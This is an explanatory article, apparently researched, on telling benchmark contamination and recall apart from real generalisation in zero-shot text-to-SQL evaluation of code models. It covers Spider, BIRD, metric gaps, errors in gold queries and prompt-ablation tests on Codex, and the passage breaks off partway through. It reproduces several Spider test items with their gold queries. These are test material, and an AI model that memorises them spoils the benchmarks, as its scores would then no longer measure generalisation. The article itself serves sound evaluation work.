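# Telling memorised test data from real generalisation in zero-shot tests of code-generating language models

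## What a zero-shot code score measures, and how test data gets into training

Large language models write computer code from instructions in ordinary language. Researchers measure this ability with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, each with a reference answer or an automatic check. In a zero-shot evaluation, the prompt contains the task and its context but no solved examples, and nobody has deliberately trained the model for that benchmark. A high score suggests that the model can program, but the test may have been in its training data, because most well-known benchmarks are on the public web and developers train their models on text and code from there. If so, part of the score may come from that exposure, and that part will not carry over when a company uses the model on its own database.

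Text-to-SQL is the task of turning a question about a database into a query in SQL, the standard language of relational databases. It is a useful test case because a model's training data may include some parts of a test item, such as the tables, but not others.

### A text-to-SQL item

In *Evaluating the Text-to-SQL Capabilities of Large Language Models*, Rajkumar, Li and Bahdanau (2022) gave Codex, an early OpenAI model for code, the following item.

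| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Schema (shortened) | `CREATE TABLE airports (City, Country, AirportName, AirportCode)` |
| Question | Give the city and country for the Alton airport. |
| Gold query | `SELECT City, Country FROM AIRPORTS WHERE AirportName = "Alton"` |
| Model output | `SELECT City, Country FROM airports WHERE AirportCode = 'ALN'` |

The schema lists the database's tables, columns and links between tables, usually as CREATE TABLE statements. The gold query is the human-written reference answer. The prompt in this run contained the schema, three sample rows from every table, and the question.

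Codex's query used the right table and returned the right columns, but it filtered on a three-letter airport code that isn't in the question. Some scoring rules compare the form of the model's query with that of the reference query, and others run both and compare the results. Codex's query failed a strict rule of the second kind, which runs both queries on a set of generated databases and requires the same result on every one.

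### Spider and the other benchmarks

The airport question comes from the Spider benchmark (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2018). Eleven students spent about 1,000 hours writing its 10,181 questions and 5,693 distinct queries for 200 databases on subjects from colleges to television shows.

Yu and colleagues designed Spider to guard against memorisation. Most earlier benchmarks used one database for both training and testing, and the same query often appeared in both sets with only the English reworded, so a system could score well by storing query templates and choosing among them. Spider puts different databases in each set: 146 for training, including those from six older datasets, 20 for development (1,034 questions) and 40 for testing (2,147 questions). The TypeSQL system matched 33.0% of the gold queries in the test set when questions about the same database could appear in both training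 and testing, but 8.2% when the databases were kept apart.

That protection covers only Spider's own training file. Keeping the test databases out of that file was enough for the systems of 2018, which learned their SQL from it. A language model trained on a large part of the web may have seen the test databases elsewhere. *Agentic-SQL Revisited* (2026) still says the split ensures that scores reflect generalisation to unseen schemas and not memorisation, which is true of a system that learns only from Spider's training file but unproven for any general-purpose model.

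Anyone can download Spider's development set, gold queries included, and many zero-shot results come from it. The organisers originally held back the test set and scored the systems that teams submitted. *RH-SQL* (2024) still describes the test set as unpublished, but it is now public. *Skeletons Matter* (2025) reports results on both Spider sets and omits only the test set of another benchmark, BIRD, because it was not public. For recent models, Spider's test set therefore deserves the same suspicion as its development set.

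Spider sorts its items into four difficulty levels by counting the components of the gold query. Counting the cars with more than four cylinders is easy (one table, one condition). Counting the concerts at each stadium is medium, because the query has to join two tables and group the rows. Finding the European countries with at least three car makers is hard. Averaging life expectancy over the countries where English is not the official language is extra hard, because it needs one query inside another. By the count in *RH-SQL*, about 24% of the development set is easy, 43% medium, 17% hard and 16% extra hard. These levels describe the structure of the answer, and a model may have seen even a complicated answer in training. The life-expectancy item appears as an example in the 2018 paper and, in slightly different words, on the front page of the *Spider* GitHub repository.

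In 2022, Codex scored 67% on the Spider development set under a looser rule that counts a query as correct if it returns the right result on one database. By 2025, an agent system scored 91.2% on Spider and 73.0% on BIRD, but 21.3% on *Spider 2.0*, a successor that uses workflows from real companies. The drop does not measure contamination, because the new tasks are also much harder.

Four other benchmarks matter here:

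- BIRD is a text-to-SQL benchmark with larger databases: 12,751 question and query pairs on 95 databases that take up 33.4 GB, according to *Text-to-SQL based on Large Language Models and Database Keyword Search* (2025).
- HumanEval consists of 164 short Python functions that a model has to complete from a description, with unit tests as the check.
- MBPP (Mostly Basic Python Problems) has about a thousand entry-level Python tasks.
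- SWE-bench Verified has 500 real issues from open-source Python projects, each with a gold patch, the code change that a human developer wrote to resolve it.

### Contamination, recall and inflation

When a model does well on Spider, someone may object that it has "seen the test". This can mean three different things, and each needs different evidence.

Saying that a model has memorised test data can mean three things. The first is contamination, which means that the training data contains test items or equivalent material, whether or not this changed the score. The second is recall, which means that the model produces all or part of an answer from stored training data rather than from what the prompt supplies. Evidence of recall comes from the model's behaviour. The third is inflation, which is the amount by which the score exceeds what it would have been if the test items had never been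 in the training data. Generalisation means solving an unseen item using the prompt and general skill.

A model can train on test items, and even memorise some of them, without scoring much higher on the test. Magar and Schwartz (2022), in *Data Contamination*, showed this with BERT, a small language model of an earlier generation. They mixed a random half of the labelled items from a sentiment test into its pretraining text, then fine-tuned the model on the ordinary training set. Before fine-tuning, they measured how much better the model filled in the labels of seen items than of unseen ones, which they called memorisation. After fine-tuning, they measured the gap in task accuracy between the same two groups, which they called exploitation. With 200 copies of the leaked data, memorisation reached 60% and exploitation almost 40%. In another run, with more ordinary text around the leak, memorisation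 was 15% and exploitation under 1%, so the model had stored some labels but gained almost nothing from them. When the leak came in the first third of training, exploitation rose as high as 17% and exceeded the measured memorisation.

So a model can recite test data without scoring higher because of it, and the reverse is also possible. The percentages come from small models choosing among a few labels and should not be applied to code generation. Even so, the result suggests that a check that tests only recall may not show whether test data in training raised a model's score.

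Inflation has an exact definition. Take a test of n items. Let yᵢ be 1 if the real model solves item i and 0 if it fails, and let cᵢ be the same for a counterfactual twin, a model with identical training except that the test items were never in it. Then

inflation = (1/n) × Σ (yᵢ − cᵢ)

The share of leaked items is a poor guide to the inflation in a score. In an invented example, 300 items of a 1,000-item test have leaked. The real model solves 290 of the 300, and its twin would have solved 240. Both solve 490 of the other 700. The real score is 78% and the clean score is 73%, so the inflation is 5 points, although 30% of the test leaked. Dropping the leaked items does not recover the clean score either, because the leaked items in this example were easier than the rest. It gives 490 out of 700, or 70%.

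Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, used real twins, the Hubble models. The two models in each pair share the same training, except that one also received items from five benchmarks, none of them for coding, in up to 256 copies. In their simulations, leaking easy items made little difference because the model would have solved them anyway, while leaking hard items turned wrong answers into right ones. Training on a leaked item can also help the model solve other items in the test, and they count that gain as generalisation. Under the definition above it is part of the inflation, because it would not have happened without the leak.

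Hardly anyone else has a twin, because making one takes a second full training run. Wei and colleagues note that developers in practice have only the contaminated model. Outsiders usually lack the training data as well. Li and Flanigan (2024), in *Task Contamination*, add that even when a developer names its sources, crawling them again is laborious and may return different data, and a plain text search misses items in another file format. Ranaldi, Ruzzetti and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Impact of Data Contamination of Large Language Models*, accept that they can only estimate contamination in GPT-3.5, a closed OpenAI model, from its inputs and outputs. An outsider who wants to estimate the inflation needs a substitute for the twin, such as a similar test that the model cannot have seen, and any other difference between the substitute and the original also affects the estimate.

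### What leaks, and when

A text-to-SQL benchmark can leak in pieces, and the pieces differ in what they are worth at test time.

| Leaked material | Where a crawler or developer finds it | Help at test time |
|---|---|---|
| Question and query pairs | Development files, re-hosted copies, fine-tuning collections | The whole answer, including choices that the question leaves open |
| Queries alone | The gold files that scoring scripts read | Typical joins, column names and values for that database; the model must still match query to question |
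| Schemas | Database dumps, tutorials, textbooks | Little if the prompt gives the full schema, more if the prompt leaves part of it out |
| Table contents | Database files, Wikipedia tables | How the database writes its values, such as codes and abbreviations |
| Reworded copies | Published variants and translations | Nearly as much as the original pair where the gold query stays the same |

Spider's questions and their gold queries are easy to find online. Its repository documents a plain-text format that puts each question next to its gold query, and *Adapt and Decompose* (2023) traces a file of development-set answers to GitHub. The data has also been copied to other sites. For example, *Spider Databases (SQLite)*, a page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, offers the databases, the development file and the gold SQL in one archive.

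Many of the databases were public before Spider existed. Yu and colleagues took about 70 from college courses, SQL tutorials, online data files and textbooks, adapted about 40 from a website of ready-made schemas, and assembled the other 90 from Wikipedia tables. A model could therefore have learned a Spider schema without training on Spider itself. Ranaldi and colleagues argue that a dataset released after a model's training is less new to the model than its release date suggests if it draws on Wikipedia or the data-sharing site Kaggle.

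Reworded copies of test problems often come from researchers. According to *Solid-SQL* (2024), Spider-Syn swaps words in the questions for synonyms, and Spider-Realistic removes the column names from the questions but keeps the SQL unchanged. *A Survey on Text-to-SQL Parsing* (2022) also describes CSpider, which has the same pairs in Chinese, and Spider-DK, in which 270 of the 535 pairs are unchanged from the original. Researchers made these datasets mostly to test robustness, but in a training corpus they act as semantic duplicates, items that pose a test problem again in other words or code.

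Researchers disagree on whether a partial leak counts as contamination. Palavalli, Bertsch and Gormley (*A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models*, 2024) reserve the term for leaks that carry some signal about the right answer, so by their definition a model that has seen only a test's inputs is not contaminated. Ranaldi and colleagues, however, treat knowledge of Spider's schemas as a sign of contamination. An auditor does best to record input-only leaks separately from leaks that carry signal about the answer, because a known schema can raise the score under one prompt and have no effect under another.

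Palavalli and colleagues also measured the effect of partial leaks, though on summarisation and question answering, and with GPT-2 Large, a 2019 model. Models trained on the test's reference summaries without the documents did worse than models trained on no test data. Training on whole test items helped with summarisation, but mostly no more than training on an equal amount of similar material from outside the test. Some of the apparent gain from a leak may therefore come from familiarity with the kind of text. Gold queries alone would probably help more than those summaries did, because a query names its tables and columns and so points to the database it belongs to.

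*A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (2025) stresses that test data can leak in at any stage of a model's lifecycle. Pretraining, the first and largest stage, uses whatever the crawl has collected, and older tests have had more time to spread. The volunteer reports in the *Data Contamination Report from the 2024 CONDA Shared Task* (2024) mostly link GPT-3 (2020) to test sets from 2016, and GPT-4 (2023) to test sets from 2018 to 2022. These reports also depend on which tests people chose to check.

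Fine-tuning uses far less data than pretraining, so each example has more influence. The public collection sql-create-context contains 78,577 examples drawn from Spider and an older benchmark, WikiSQL. Each example consists of a question, CREATE TABLE statements and the matching query, which amounts to a zero-shot prompt with its answer. A developer who adds the collection to a general training mix therefore trains on Spider's material without intending to. Reinforcement learning can also expose a model to test data. If a developer rewards the model whenever its query returns the same rows as a test item's gold query, the model can learn the right answer without being trained on the gold query itself.

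Test data can also leak after a model is released. To test a model behind a company's interface, researchers have to send it the questions, and the company may keep them for later training. Li and Flanigan suspect this happened with a financial dataset called FOMC. Its creators tested OpenAI's models on it before publishing it, and later versions of those models did notably well. This is unconfirmed, but even a hidden test set could leak this way, or at least its questions and schemas could.

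### What "zero-shot" leaves open

None of these routes is visible in the prompt. "Zero-shot" means that the prompt contained no solved examples and that nobody set out to train the model for the benchmark. The term does not cover what the training data happened to contain. Li and Flanigan would call a model zero-shot only if it has seen no examples of the task at all, and they call the presence of such examples task contamination. By that standard hardly any current model could take a zero-shot SQL test, since the web is full of questions with SQL answers. Palavalli and colleagues do not count practice on the same kind of task as contamination, though it may break the zero-shot assumption. Their distinction suits the practical question better, because a buyer benefits from a model's general practice in SQL but not from its familiarity with Spider's 20 development databases.

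A single answer can also combine recall and generalisation. In the airport query, Codex took the table and column names from the schema in front of it, but not the code ALN. Rajkumar and colleagues attribute such shortcuts either to specific table values or to world knowledge from pretraining. If ALN came from world knowledge, this is recall without contamination, since airport codes are all over the web. Codex lost a point for using the code.

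A model could earn the point on the life-expectancy item by mixing the two. The gold query looks for languages whose `IsOfficial` value is "T", but a prompt that lists only table and column names does not show whether the database uses "T", "yes" or 1. A model that writes the correct nested query with "T" may have reasoned out the structure and either guessed the value or recalled it from a copy of the database, or it may have recalled the whole query. The score is the same in each case. Changing the stored value to "yes" and adding a sample row to the prompt can help distinguish these cases. A model that works from the prompt will then write "yes", while one that relies on a memorised copy may still write "T".

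## Exact match, execution accuracy and what the gap between them shows

The easiest check for copying uses scores that many Spider studies already report. If a model's queries return the right rows but seldom look like the gold queries, the model seems unlikely to have copied them. The strength of this argument depends on what each score compares.

### The three scores

Call the gold query g and the model's query q, and write R(q, d) for the rows that q returns on database d.

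- **Exact match:** q passes if, for every clause (SELECT, WHERE, GROUP BY and so on), the set of parts in q equals the set of parts in g.
- **Execution accuracy:** q passes if R(q, d₀) = R(g, d₀), where d₀ is the database that comes with the benchmark.
- **Test-suite accuracy:** q passes if R(q, d) = R(g, d) for every database d in a suite generated for g.

Each score is the share of items that pass.

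Yu and colleagues' exact match for Spider compares each clause as a set rather than as a string, so two queries that select the same columns in a different order still match. It ignores literal values, such as the 150 in "horsepower > 150", because systems in 2018 already struggled to find the right columns. In *Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites*, Zhong, Yu and Klein (2020) report that the official script also ignored table aliases, the short names such as T1 and T2 that a query gives its tables. A bug made it skip the conditions that link joined tables as well. Across 21 systems, the official exact-match ranking had a rank correlation of 0.40 with the test-suite ranking (1 would be full agreement), and fixing the bug raised it to 0.91.

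Suppose the question is how many cars have more than 150 horsepower, and the gold query is `SELECT COUNT(*) FROM cars_data WHERE horsepower > 150`. Two models generate the following queries.

| Model's query | Exact match | Execution | Test suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: `SELECT COUNT(*) FROM cars_data JOIN car_names ON id = makeid WHERE horsepower > 150` | fail | pass | pass |
| B: `SELECT COUNT(*) FROM cars_data WHERE horsepower > 200` | pass | fail | fail |

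Query A, adapted from an example in Zhong and colleagues, makes an unnecessary join to a second table but counts the same cars. Query B, an invented example, counts the wrong cars but still passes exact match because only a literal differs.

Execution accuracy can accept a wrong query that returns the right rows by luck. Ideally a scorer would check that the predicted and gold queries agree on every possible database, but no general procedure can decide that. Zhong and colleagues approximate this check with a suite of test databases. From each gold query they made an average of 94 "neighbours", each with one change, such as > in place of >= or a missing condition. They then generated 1,000 random databases for each schema and kept those that distinguished the gold query from neighbours the databases already kept had missed, which left about 42 databases per query. Spider's own databases had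 failed to distinguish 5% of the neighbours from the gold query, while the random ones failed on fewer than 1%. They also read 100 queries that the suite accepted and exact match rejected, and all 100 were equivalent to the gold query.

Studies also differ in how they treat literal values when they run a query. Yu and colleagues planned to give systems the gold values, while Zhong and colleagues tried the gold values in every possible slot of the model's query. Either method replaces the model's own values, and a remembered value is one of the few visible traces recall can leave. An auditor should therefore check the raw queries as well as the scores.

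### What low exact match rules out

Rajkumar and colleagues argued against memorisation from the style of Codex's queries. Spider's gold queries consistently alias their tables as T1, T2 and so on, and Codex never did. The aliases alone would not have lowered Codex's exact-match score, since the scoring script does not check them. In the more general form of the argument, high execution accuracy with low exact match is supposed to show that the model did not copy.

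The exact-match score sets an upper limit on the share of answers copied verbatim from the gold queries, because a word-for-word copy always passes exact match. In *Text-to-SQL Empowered by Large Language Models*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4 on Spider's development set without solved examples and measured 22.1% exact match and 72.3% execution accuracy, so at most 22.1% of the answers were verbatim copies. The true share is probably far lower, because a question such as "How many singers are there?" has one obvious query that any competent programmer would write.

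The other 50 points of execution accuracy are a different matter. They are compatible with at least three kinds of exposure:

- The model may know the schema from a tutorial or from the benchmark's files. That helps it find the right table and column, and it leaves no mark on the style of the query.
- It may remember the solution but write it in its own style. A model can store the fact that a question wants the maker's ID number and not the maker's name, and then express this in SQL that looks nothing like the gold query. Reinforcement learning that rewards matching rows would have this effect.
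- It may have trained on a copy in which somebody rewrote the SQL. Even perfect recitation of that copy can fail exact match.

High exact match does not prove copying either. T5-3B, a much smaller model fine-tuned on Spider's training file, reached 71% exact match on the development set, and its execution accuracy in published runs was between 71% and 74%. The two scores were close even though the development databases do not appear in the training file, because the model had learned how Spider's annotators write SQL.

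### Solved examples and Spider's house style

That way of writing is partly arbitrary. When several equivalent queries were possible, Yu and colleagues had all their annotators choose the same pattern, because inconsistent answers to similar questions would have made training harder. Reviewers checked that the annotators had followed it. Exact match therefore measures agreement with a convention as well as correctness, and a model with no examples in its prompt has to guess the convention.

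Gao and colleagues' results show how quickly a model picks it up. They added solved examples from Spider's training file, which cover different databases from the one in the question. They chose five examples at random in one condition, and five whose questions and likely queries resembled the target in another.

| Model | No examples: exact match / execution | Five random examples | Five similar examples |
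|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 22.1 / 72.3 | 51.6 / 79.5 | 71.9 / 82.4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34.6 / 74.4 | 52.9 / 75.7 | 66.7 / 78.1 |
| text-davinci-003 | 31.7 / 71.7 | 49.0 / 72.1 | 67.7 / 80.5 |
| Vicuna-33B (three examples, not five) | 6.9 / 43.7 | 16.8 / 46.9 | 30.7 / 53.6 |

Adding five random examples to the prompt raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's exact match by 18 points but its execution accuracy by only 1.3 points. The model solved about as many questions as before but wrote more of its answers the way Spider's annotators do. With similar examples, GPT-4's gap between the two scores shrank from 50 points to 10. Its training data had not changed, so the gap does not measure how much a model has copied.

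The Spider examples may have cued GPT-4 to recall Spider's answers. Its execution accuracy also rose by 7 to 10 points, so these numbers cannot rule this out. Recall is a poor explanation for the results of GPT-3.5 Turbo and text-davinci-003 with random examples, because recalled answers would have raised their execution accuracy too.

The gap also changes when the prompt contains no examples. GPT-3.5 Turbo reached 51.5% exact match and 78.4% execution accuracy with a prompt that laid out the schema differently, included the links between tables, and told the model to return SQL "with no explanation". That gap is 27 points, compared with 40 for the prompt in the table.

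Rajkumar and colleagues saw a similar change of style in Codex on GeoQuery, an older benchmark of questions about US geography. Its gold queries use odd aliases such as `STATEalias0`. Without examples, Codex found the least populous state by sorting the states and taking the first. With ten examples, it used `STATEalias0` and compared each population with the minimum, exactly as the gold query does. Rajkumar and colleagues picked these cases by hand, so the cases show that the effect exists but not how common it is. They still weaken the argument from T1 and T2. If ten examples can change a model's aliases, the absence of Spider's aliases when the prompt contains none is only weak evidence about what the model has stored.

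Recent studies rarely allow the same comparison, because many no longer report exact match. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Battle of the Large Language Models*, dropped it, arguing that it penalises models for differences of style. De Carvalho, Júnior and de Oliveira, in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Text-to-SQL in Brazilian Portuguese and English*, tested seventeen models, the newest from spring 2025, and reported execution accuracy for all of them. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best in English, with 73%. For that model alone, they also scored the match clause by clause using F1, which combines the share of the gold query's parts that the model wrote with the share of the model's own parts that were right. It scored 0.88 on SELECT, 0.76 on WHERE and 0.51 on set operators such as EXCEPT and INTERSECT. Some of the low score on set operators may reflect style rather than error, because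 SQL offers easy alternatives to them. Zhong and colleagues give a case in which `NOT IN` does the same job as `EXCEPT`.

Exact-match and execution scores from different studies should not be used to compute a gap. De Carvalho and colleagues measured 35% to 41% execution accuracy for GPT-4o, about half of what Gao and colleagues measured for the older GPT-4. A drop that large between related models points to differences in the prompt or scoring rather than in the models' knowledge. To get the gap for a current model, an auditor has to compute both scores on the same saved outputs.

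### Right on one database, wrong on others

A second gap lies between execution accuracy and test-suite accuracy. Codex scored 67.0% on execution and 55.1% on the test suite, so almost 12% of its queries returned the right rows on Spider's own database but the wrong rows on at least one generated database. Sun and colleagues found nearly the same gap for GPT-3.5, which scored 70.9% and 59.4%. The gap was smaller for systems trained on Spider, at 6 points for T5-3B with access to the database contents and an average of 6.5 points for the 21 systems that Zhong and colleagues scored.

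Convention again explains part of the difference. When the question asks for the country with the lowest population, Spider's gold query sorts the countries by population and takes the first, while Codex's query returns every country whose population equals the minimum. The results differ only when countries tie for the lowest population. A random database may well contain such a tie, and Codex's query is then marked wrong, although its answer is arguably the better one.

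Memorisation can also widen this gap. A model that has memorised the contents of a Spider database, and relies on them, will do well on that database and fail on generated ones with other contents. A wide gap is therefore a reason to read the failed queries. A model that has memorised the gold query passes both tests, so a narrow gap does not rule out memorisation.

Rajkumar and colleagues sampled 100 Codex queries that ran without an error but failed the test suite. A human annotator accepted 31 of them as reasonable answers. These included 8 with a useful extra column, 5 that chose a different column from the gold query and 4 that treated ties differently. Scaled up to the whole development set, such acceptable answers make up about 11% of Codex's output, so a lenient human marker would have given Codex roughly 66%, compared with 55% from the test suite. Another 14 were what Rajkumar and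 colleagues call shortcuts, in which Codex filtered on a value that the question does not contain.

### Where the shortcut values came from

Rajkumar and colleagues show three of the shortcuts. The model could have taken each value from the prompt, from general knowledge or from a memorised copy of the database, and the most likely source differs from case to case.

When asked how many models the American Motor Company makes, Codex filtered on `Maker = 1`. General reading wouldn't reveal the company's number in a particular database, but the prompt showed three rows of every table, and a maker numbered 1 is probably in the first row of its table. The simplest explanation is that Codex read the number there and skipped a join.

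When asked for templates of the type "Presentation", Codex filtered on the code `PPT`. A table of template types is usually short, so the sample rows may have shown the code. If they did not, the code would still be easy to guess because `.ppt` is a PowerPoint file extension.

`ALN`, in the query about Alton airport, is harder to explain from the prompt, because three sample rows from a long table of airports are unlikely to include Alton. That leaves general knowledge or a remembered copy of the data as the source. It is impossible to tell which from the query, because ALN is the airport's real code and either source would supply it. The query fails the test suite because the suite's generated databases pair the name Alton with arbitrary codes. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that a random database can contradict real-world facts, and that a query relying on such a fact then counts as wrong.

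The Alton item belongs to Spider's `flight_2` database, where *GBV-SQL* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found stray spaces in the text columns that cause many gold queries to fail. If Alton's name has such a space after it, the gold query returns nothing on the original database, while Codex's query finds the airport because it filters on the airport code.

None of the three values is good evidence that Codex had memorised Spider. Good evidence would be a value that is in the database but not in the prompt, and that could not be learned or guessed from any other source. Internal ID numbers are the best candidates. If Codex had correctly written `Maker = 17` for a company not shown in the sample rows, the most plausible explanation would be that it had memorised a copy of the database.

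### How often the gold query is wrong

All three scores take the gold query as correct. Recent audits show how risky that is.

Chen and colleagues had three students with good SQL skills check Spider's development set. Two of them inspected every item independently, and the third settled their disagreements. *MCI-SQL* (2026) describes a 15-day revision of BIRD's development set, in which wrong logic was the most common fault in the gold SQL. Jin, Choi and colleagues used an AI agent to test each gold query against its database in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026). Human experts then confirmed or rejected every error it reported and looked for similar ones nearby. This audit covered BIRD Mini-Dev, an official subset of BIRD's development set, and the public part of Spider 2.0-Snow, a version of Spider 2.0 for the Snowflake cloud database. The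 paper also cites an earlier audit of Mini-Dev by the company Arcwise.

| Audit | Benchmark | Items with errors |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Spider development set | 245 of 1,034 (24%) |
| Chen and colleagues | BIRD development set, 10% sample | over 30% |
| *MCI-SQL* | BIRD development set | 412 of 1,534 (27%) |
| Arcwise (2024) | BIRD Mini-Dev | 161 of 498 (32%) |
| Jin and colleagues | BIRD Mini-Dev | 263 of 498 (53%) |
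| Jin and colleagues | Spider 2.0-Snow | 76 of 121 (63%) |

The rates for BIRD differ by a factor of two, partly because the auditors used different tools and partly because they counted different things. Jin and colleagues include questions with more than one reasonable reading and items with a false hint, even where the SQL does what the hint says. Their figure for Spider 2.0-Snow is for the gold queries as of August 2025, which the benchmark's developers revised that October. Even the lowest rate, though, exceeds most score differences between competing systems.

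These errors change scores a good deal. Jin and colleagues corrected 48 of 100 randomly chosen BIRD items and scored 16 systems before and after. CHESS, an agent system, rose from 62% to 81%, while SFT CodeS-15B, a model fine-tuned for text-to-SQL, fell from 56% to 52%. The systems' rankings before and after the corrections were only weakly correlated, with a rank correlation of 0.32.

Chen and colleagues' audit of Spider is less neutral, because they were also defending their own system's score. Its execution accuracy rose from 79.6% to 96.5% once they removed the flawed items. The distribution of errors is still informative, because a system that writes correct SQL tends to fail where the gold query is wrong. They found 183 benchmark errors among the roughly 211 items that the system failed, and only 62 among the roughly 823 that it passed.

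For the same reason, a leak inflates the score most on these items. A model trained without the leak gets no point even when it answers the question correctly, while the same model trained with it gets the point by reproducing the memorised gold query.

### Why a shared mistake is stronger evidence

An odd mistake that the model shares with the gold query can be strong evidence of recall, just as the same strange wrong answer from two pupils suggests copying. A correct answer is weak evidence, because a capable model would probably have produced it anyway.

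The weight of such evidence is the probability of the output if the model recalled the gold query, divided by its probability if the model did not. In an invented example, a model that recalls an item reproduces the gold query 90% of the time. Without recall, it would answer correctly 75% of the time and make one particular odd mistake 1% of the time. A correct answer then has a ratio of 0.9/0.75, or 1.2. If the gold query contains the odd mistake and the model repeats it, the ratio is 0.9/0.01, or 90. An auditor who initially put the probability of recall at 10% should raise it to 12% after seeing the correct answer, or to 91% after seeing the mistake.

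The calculation assumes the mistake is arbitrary, but many errors in gold queries are not. In one BIRD item, the question's hint equates grades 1 to 12 with "K-12", which also includes kindergarten. The hint is part of the prompt, so a model that repeats this error has only followed instructions.

Other errors are common slips. Annotators of several BIRD items forgot the keyword DISTINCT inside COUNT, so their queries counted some things twice. On two of these items (numbers 1286 and 1302), SFT CodeS-15B also left it out and was marked correct, while CHESS included it and was marked wrong until Jin and colleagues corrected the gold query. This pattern is weak evidence of recall. Recall would produce it, but programmers often forget DISTINCT, and a model fine-tuned on queries by the same kind of annotator could learn the habit without seeing any test items.

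Spider 2.0-Snow has better candidates. In seven of its questions, the gold query strips quotation marks from the output, the question does not mention this, and the scoring script fails any answer that keeps them. An agent might strip the marks once unprompted. If it did so on all seven questions, but not on similar questions where the gold query keeps them, the pattern would be hard to explain without recall. The same reasoning applies to SWE-bench tasks that a model solves even though the description omits something the tests require.

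One of Spider's own gold queries would make a cleaner test. It selects cities with a population `BETWEEN 160000 AND 90000`, which returns nothing because no number is in that range. If the question gives a sensible upper limit and the model still writes 90000, it has almost certainly seen the gold query. Someone has to read the SQL to notice this, because exact match does not check the numbers and the other two scores pass any query that also returns nothing.

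To use shared mistakes systematically, an auditor can start from the published lists of corrected items and discard those where the prompt or a common habit explains the error. The auditor then needs a base rate for the remaining errors, which could come from giving the same questions to programmers who have never seen the benchmark and counting how often they make the same mistakes. A model that repeats several arbitrary errors has very probably recalled those items, but a correct query does not show that the item was absent from training, because the model may have seen the faulty query and still written a better one.

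## Removing information from the prompt

A model needs the table and column names in the prompt to work out a database query, but not to recall one it has memorised. An auditor can therefore score the same items several times, starting with the question alone and then adding the schema, the keys that link the tables, and some sample rows. If the model depends on the prompt, its score should fall sharply without the schema. A correct query that uses names missing from the prompt suggests memorisation, unless those names are easy to guess.

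The method adapts an older check on datasets, described by Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*. Researchers train a new model on only part of each input, such as a question about an image without the image. If that model scores well, the part it saw is enough to predict many of the answers. To check for contamination, an auditor instead withholds part of the prompt from the already trained model, which can fill the gap only by guessing or by drawing on its earlier training.

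### Codex with more and less of the schema

Rajkumar and colleagues ran this comparison on Codex in 2022, using Spider's development set. One question in the set is "What is Kyle's id?", for a database about school pupils.

| Prompt | What it adds for the Kyle question | Queries that run | Execution accuracy | Test-suite accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | An instruction to use SQLite, and the question | 14.0% | 8.3% | 8.2% |
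| Brief schema | `Highschooler(ID, name, grade)` and two more tables | 83.8% | 56.8% | 47.5% |
| CREATE TABLE statements | Column types, primary keys and foreign keys | 89.8% | 59.9% | 50.0% |
| The same with three sample rows per table | Rows such as `1510 Jordan 9` | 91.6% | 67.0% | 55.1% |

Most of the gain came from the bare names of the tables and columns. Types and keys added about 3 points and sample rows another 7. Ten rows per table did worse than three (63.3%). When the prompt contained only the question, 86% of the queries failed to run, probably mostly because they referred to a table or column that does not exist. An auditor can also remove one part of the schema at a time, such as the foreign keys, and compare the drop in score with the drop on an unseen set.

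### What the 8.3% consists of

The 8.3% amounts to about 86 of the 1,034 questions. Rajkumar and colleagues do not list them, so their source is open. Three items show the range of possibilities:

- "How many singers are there?" needs only `SELECT COUNT(*) FROM singer`, and the question all but names the table.
- "List names of conductors in descending order of years of work" needs a table called `conductor`, which is easy to guess, and a column called `Year_of_Work`, which is harder. A guess of `years_of_work` would fail.
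- "What is Kyle's id?" needs the table `Highschooler`. Nothing in the question suggests a school, and a guesser would more likely try `users` or `people`.

A correct answer to the singer question is no evidence of recall, while a correct answer to the Kyle question would be strong evidence.

The other numbers are fairly consistent with guessing. Of the queries that ran, 59% were correct, compared with 73% under the fullest prompt, so Codex did reasonably well when it guessed the right names. Nearly all the correct queries also passed the test suite, as expected for simple counts and lookups, but recalled gold queries would pass it too.

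Comparing models does not show whether Codex memorised the answers either. With the question alone, Cushman, the smaller Codex model, scored 8.5%, and curie, a GPT-3 model without Codex's extra training on GitHub code, scored 2.9%. Codex may have learned from GitHub how programmers usually name tables, or it may have learned some of Spider's answers there. To tell which, someone would have to go through the 86 queries and mark every table or column name that the question does not suggest.

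Even without that analysis, the score means Codex cannot have recalled complete, correct answers to more than 8.3% of the questions under this prompt.

### The case against memorisation in Codex

Rajkumar and colleagues knew that Spider's development set was on GitHub and that Codex had trained on code from there. They gave several reasons to think that memorisation did not explain their results, but each reason rules out only some kinds of memorisation.

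Codex was prompted with verbatim fragments of `dev.sql`, the file in Spider's repository that lists each development question with its gold query, and did not reproduce any of the file. It is therefore unlikely to have memorised this file word for word. The test does not rule out memorisation from copies of the same pairs in other formats, and a model may have memorised an answer without being able to continue the text around it.

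Their next piece of evidence is the weak question-only score. The question-only prompt looks more like `dev.sql` than any of their other prompts, so it gave Codex the best chance to recall answers from that file, but Codex mostly failed. They add that most of Codex's performance depends on schemas, which the file does not contain. This rules out the simplest explanation, that the model reads a question and recalls the query stored next to it. Codex could still have learned from another source in which the schema and the query appear together, as later models could have from the sql-create-context collection.

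The absence of Spider's T1 and T2 aliases from Codex's queries, another of their reasons, counts only against word-for-word copying.

The Spider-Realistic test set comes from *Structure-Grounded Pretraining for Text-to-SQL* (2020). Its makers were concerned that Spider's questions often repeat the column names, which makes it easy to match words to columns. They selected 508 of the harder development questions, in which the query compares a column with a value or uses a column in a clause such as ORDER BY. They rewrote these questions by hand to remove or paraphrase the column names, except for columns that the query returns. For example, "the stadium with the highest capacity" became the stadium "that can accommodate the most people". The share of questions that name every column the query compares with a value is 39.2% in the full development set and 1.8% in Spider-Realistic.

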